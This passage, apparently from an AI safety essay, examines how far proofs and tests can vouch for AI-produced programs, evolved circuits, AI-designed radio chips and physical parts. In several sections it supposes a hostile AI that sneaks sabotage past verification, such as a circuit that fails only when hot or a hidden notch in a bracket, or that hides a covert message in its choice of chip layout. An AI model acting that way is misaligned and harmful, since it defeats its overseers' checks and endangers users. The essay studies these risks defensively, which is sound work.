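The harm those differences can do depends on what the program can access. A sorting program in a bank's payment system may be able to read account data, use the network and slow down everything else on the machine. A proof that it sorts correctly covers none of this, and even a proof of confidentiality may not cover timing. The user can limit the damage by running the program without network access or private data, but many programs need these to be useful.

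Developers can easily replace a faulty program, as Lean's developers did after the Collatz bug. But a company can't take back a password that the program leaked, and it may not be able to recover a payment that the program sent to the wrong account.

### A circuit that needed its unconnected parts

A program's specification describes how a computer should behave, and computer makers work hard to make their machines match it. A physical design has no such layer between it and the physical world. In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex presented a circuit that worked partly through effects he had not planned, as described in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997).

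Thompson used a chip made of small cells whose functions and connections software can set. He wanted a circuit to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one, with a steady output of 5 volts for one and 0 for the other. The circuit could use a block of 100 cells but no clock, and each cell reacts about 100,000 times too fast to time the tones by itself. A string of 1,800 bits describes each circuit, so there are 2^1800 possible circuits, or about 10^542.

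A computer began with 50 random strings and loaded each one onto the real chip. It played five half-second bursts of each tone and scored the circuit by how much its average output differed between the two tones. It then bred 50 new strings from those that scored better, with occasional random changes, and repeated the test. After about 4,100 rounds, the best circuit appeared to work perfectly.

Thompson tested which cells mattered by fixing their outputs at constant values and keeping each change that did no harm. The circuit needed only 32 of the 100 cells. Some of the 32 had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit got worse when he fixed them. One of them had two working connections passing through it, but no other cell used the result it computed. Fixing its output still badly disrupted the circuit. Thompson suspected that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power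 supply or electromagnetic fields.

A verifier that modelled the chip as logic gates would have treated the unconnected cells as irrelevant. Thompson avoided this error by testing on the real chip, but his tests covered only a narrow range of conditions. The circuit worked perfectly across the 10 °C range in which it had evolved. At 43 °C its output for one tone began to flicker, and at 23.5 °C its output for the other did. When Thompson moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another of the final 50 circuits came within 0.1% of a perfect score there.

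Nobody intended these weaknesses. The score didn't depend on them, so the search didn't select against them. An AI that wanted a product to fail in hot weather could submit a circuit like this one, which would pass every test at room temperature. Thompson suggested scoring each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. That would remove many fragile circuits, but he acknowledged that no test can cover every combination of conditions.

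### Radio chips that nobody can explain

Engineers don't fully understand some of the radio components they now design with computers. *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design* (Karahan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that produces layouts in minutes. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," says Kaushik Sengupta of Princeton, who led the project, in *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs* (The Engineer).

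Vinay Chenna and Hossein Hashemi at the University of Southern California get similar results without machine learning. Gruet (2026) reports in *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* that their program divides up to seven layers of metal into tiny squares. It adds or removes one square at random, simulates the circuit and keeps the change if performance improves. A manufacturer has built the chips, including power amplifiers with an efficiency above 30%. Neither researcher can explain why the layouts work so well.

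One component has 10^324 possible layouts. Even if only one in 10^300 met the specification, 10^24 would be acceptable, and the choice among them could carry a covert message of about 80 bits. *Efficient Automatic Design of a 2D TMD FET* confirms that different transistor designs can give the same performance. *HFORD* (2026), which concerns the tiny coils in radio chips, criticises methods that search for a single solution and ignore others that perform equally well.

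How much these designs can differ in practice depends on what people test. *Machine Learning Assisted Inverse Design of Pixelated mmWave Patch Antennas* (2026) presents four AI-designed antennas, each required to reflect at most a tenth of the power sent into it at the target frequencies. Detailed simulations supported the designs, but the researchers left for later the work of building and measuring the antennas and designing for efficiency and signal direction. These omissions matter because a suitable resistor would also pass the reflection test, even though it turns the power into heat instead of radio waves.

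*Deep-Learning-Based Pixelated Microwave Filter Design and Characterization using Electro-Optical Electric-Field Measurements* (June 2026) reports laboratory measurements of the electric fields inside a finished AI-designed filter, which passes low frequencies and blocks high ones. According to the paper, earlier work on AI-designed circuits mostly tested the signals at their connections, which reveals little about what happens in between. Measuring the fields inside helps engineers understand how a strange layout works, and could expose a part that does something unexpected. It doesn't establish how the filter will behave at other temperatures or after years of use.

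Relying on simulation adds another risk, because a search for the best simulated score can favor designs that the simulator overrates. By the selection formula, if the simulator greatly overrates one layout in 10,000, a search through 100,000 independent layouts will almost certainly find at least one of them. If the error makes that layout score higher than all the others, the search will choose it. Building and measuring the chosen layout will expose the error if the measurement covers the same property.

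Some computer-generated designs are robust. FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Engineering Researchers Use AI and 3D Printing to Reinvent Microwave Circuit Design* reports that devices designed with its method still perform well despite small variations in manufacturing. Users can also ask for more familiar layouts: *Multi-Solution Inverse Design of Pixelated Patch Antennas Using an Autoregressive Transformer* (2026) cites a method from Sengupta's group that offers styles ranging from "Classical" to "Non-Intuitive".

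Mistakes in a chip are expensive. *Design Conductor* (2026), which describes an AI agent that designed a whole processor, notes that sending a chip to be manufactured can cost tens of millions of dollars, so fixing a bug afterwards is not an option. Companies often spend more than half of a chip's budget on verification. For the most advanced chips, the manufacturing masks alone cost over $30 million, according to *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026). Thompson's circuit was an exception because he could reconfigure the chip in moments. At the other extreme, a living organism that has begun to reproduce outside the laboratory may be impossible to recall.

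### Could a proof replace the physical test?

Tegmark and Omohundro are more optimistic about physical systems. They argue that people can model such systems precisely and prove that the systems will behave safely. They imagine hardware on which running forbidden software would be as impossible as building a perpetual motion machine.

A proof of this kind is only as reliable as the model it uses. If you modeled Thompson's chip as a set of logic gates, you could prove that the unconnected cells have no effect on the output, but the real circuit would still need them. Including electrical interference would make the model more accurate, but Thompson considered it impractical to work with equations for every piece of metal and silicon.

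Engineers normally avoid this problem by dividing a circuit into parts and limiting how the parts can affect one another. A shared clock, for example, gives signals time to settle before the next part uses them. Such rules are one reason digital chips are easier to simulate than analogue ones, a difference that a Carnegie Mellon engineer describes in Communications of the ACM.

A verifier could therefore reject any design that breaks the rules its model depends on. This would exclude Thompson's circuit, and perhaps some of the best radio chips, but a proof about the remaining designs would be much stronger evidence. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal is most convincing for digital hardware that follows strict rules, and least convincing for biology, where engineers can't rebuild the system to fit the model.

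### A dangerous proof, a harmless program and a safe bracket

Some proofs are more dangerous than most programs. A common type of hash function turns a file of any length into 256 bits. There are more possible files than 256-bit strings, so two different files must share a hash. This argument proves that such a pair exists without revealing one, but an AI that had found a pair could prove the same theorem by writing out the two files.

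Lean would treat the two proofs as equal, even if only one were useful to a criminal. Digital signatures usually cover only a file's hash, so a criminal with a suitable pair of files that share a hash could get a company to sign a harmless contract and then attach the signature to a different one. The theorem was never in doubt, so the danger comes entirely from the choice of proof, and it disappears if the user deletes the proof unread.

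A program can be safer than that. Suppose an untrusted AI writes a program to find the prime factors of one large number. The user runs it on a computer with no network connection and no private data, and a separate program checks that the factors are prime and multiply to the right number. The checker then passes on the factors in ascending order, at a fixed time. Every whole number above 1 has exactly one such list, so the AI can only give the right answer or fail to give one. As long as the isolation holds, nothing else in the code matters, and the program doesn't need a proof.

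A physical design can also be safe. Suppose an AI designs a plain steel bracket for a shelf that will never carry more than 20 kilograms. Before putting up the shelf, the user tests each bracket with 200 kilograms, so a bracket that passes would have to become ten times weaker before the shelf fell. Jaeger and Hardin distinguish safety, which mostly deals with random events, from security, which deals with malicious actions. A wide margin is mainly a safety measure, so a hostile designer might still add a notch that slowly grows into a crack. But a notch is hard to hide in plain steel, and the worst likely result is a fallen shelf.

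The same AI could design a bracket that holds an engine to an aircraft wing. Aircraft parts must be light, so the safety margin would be much smaller. The bracket would also have to withstand years of vibration, and its failure could kill hundreds of people. Both brackets are physical designs, but accepting this one would be a far more serious risk.

So the danger depends more on how the output is used than on whether it is a proof, a program or a physical design. The category still matters because it limits the possible uses. People can benefit from a proof without keeping it, but a chip is useful only once it is built. The division theorem could end up in any column of the table. Someone who only needs to know that it is true can delete the proof. Someone who extracts a program from the proof also has to consider the program's speed and how the settings changed it, and someone who builds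 that program into a chip has to consider how the chip behaves when it gets hot.

Users can therefore reduce the risk by asking for no more than they need. Someone with a single number to factor should ask for the factors rather than a factoring program, and someone whose program runs well enough on an ordinary processor has no reason to accept a special chip.
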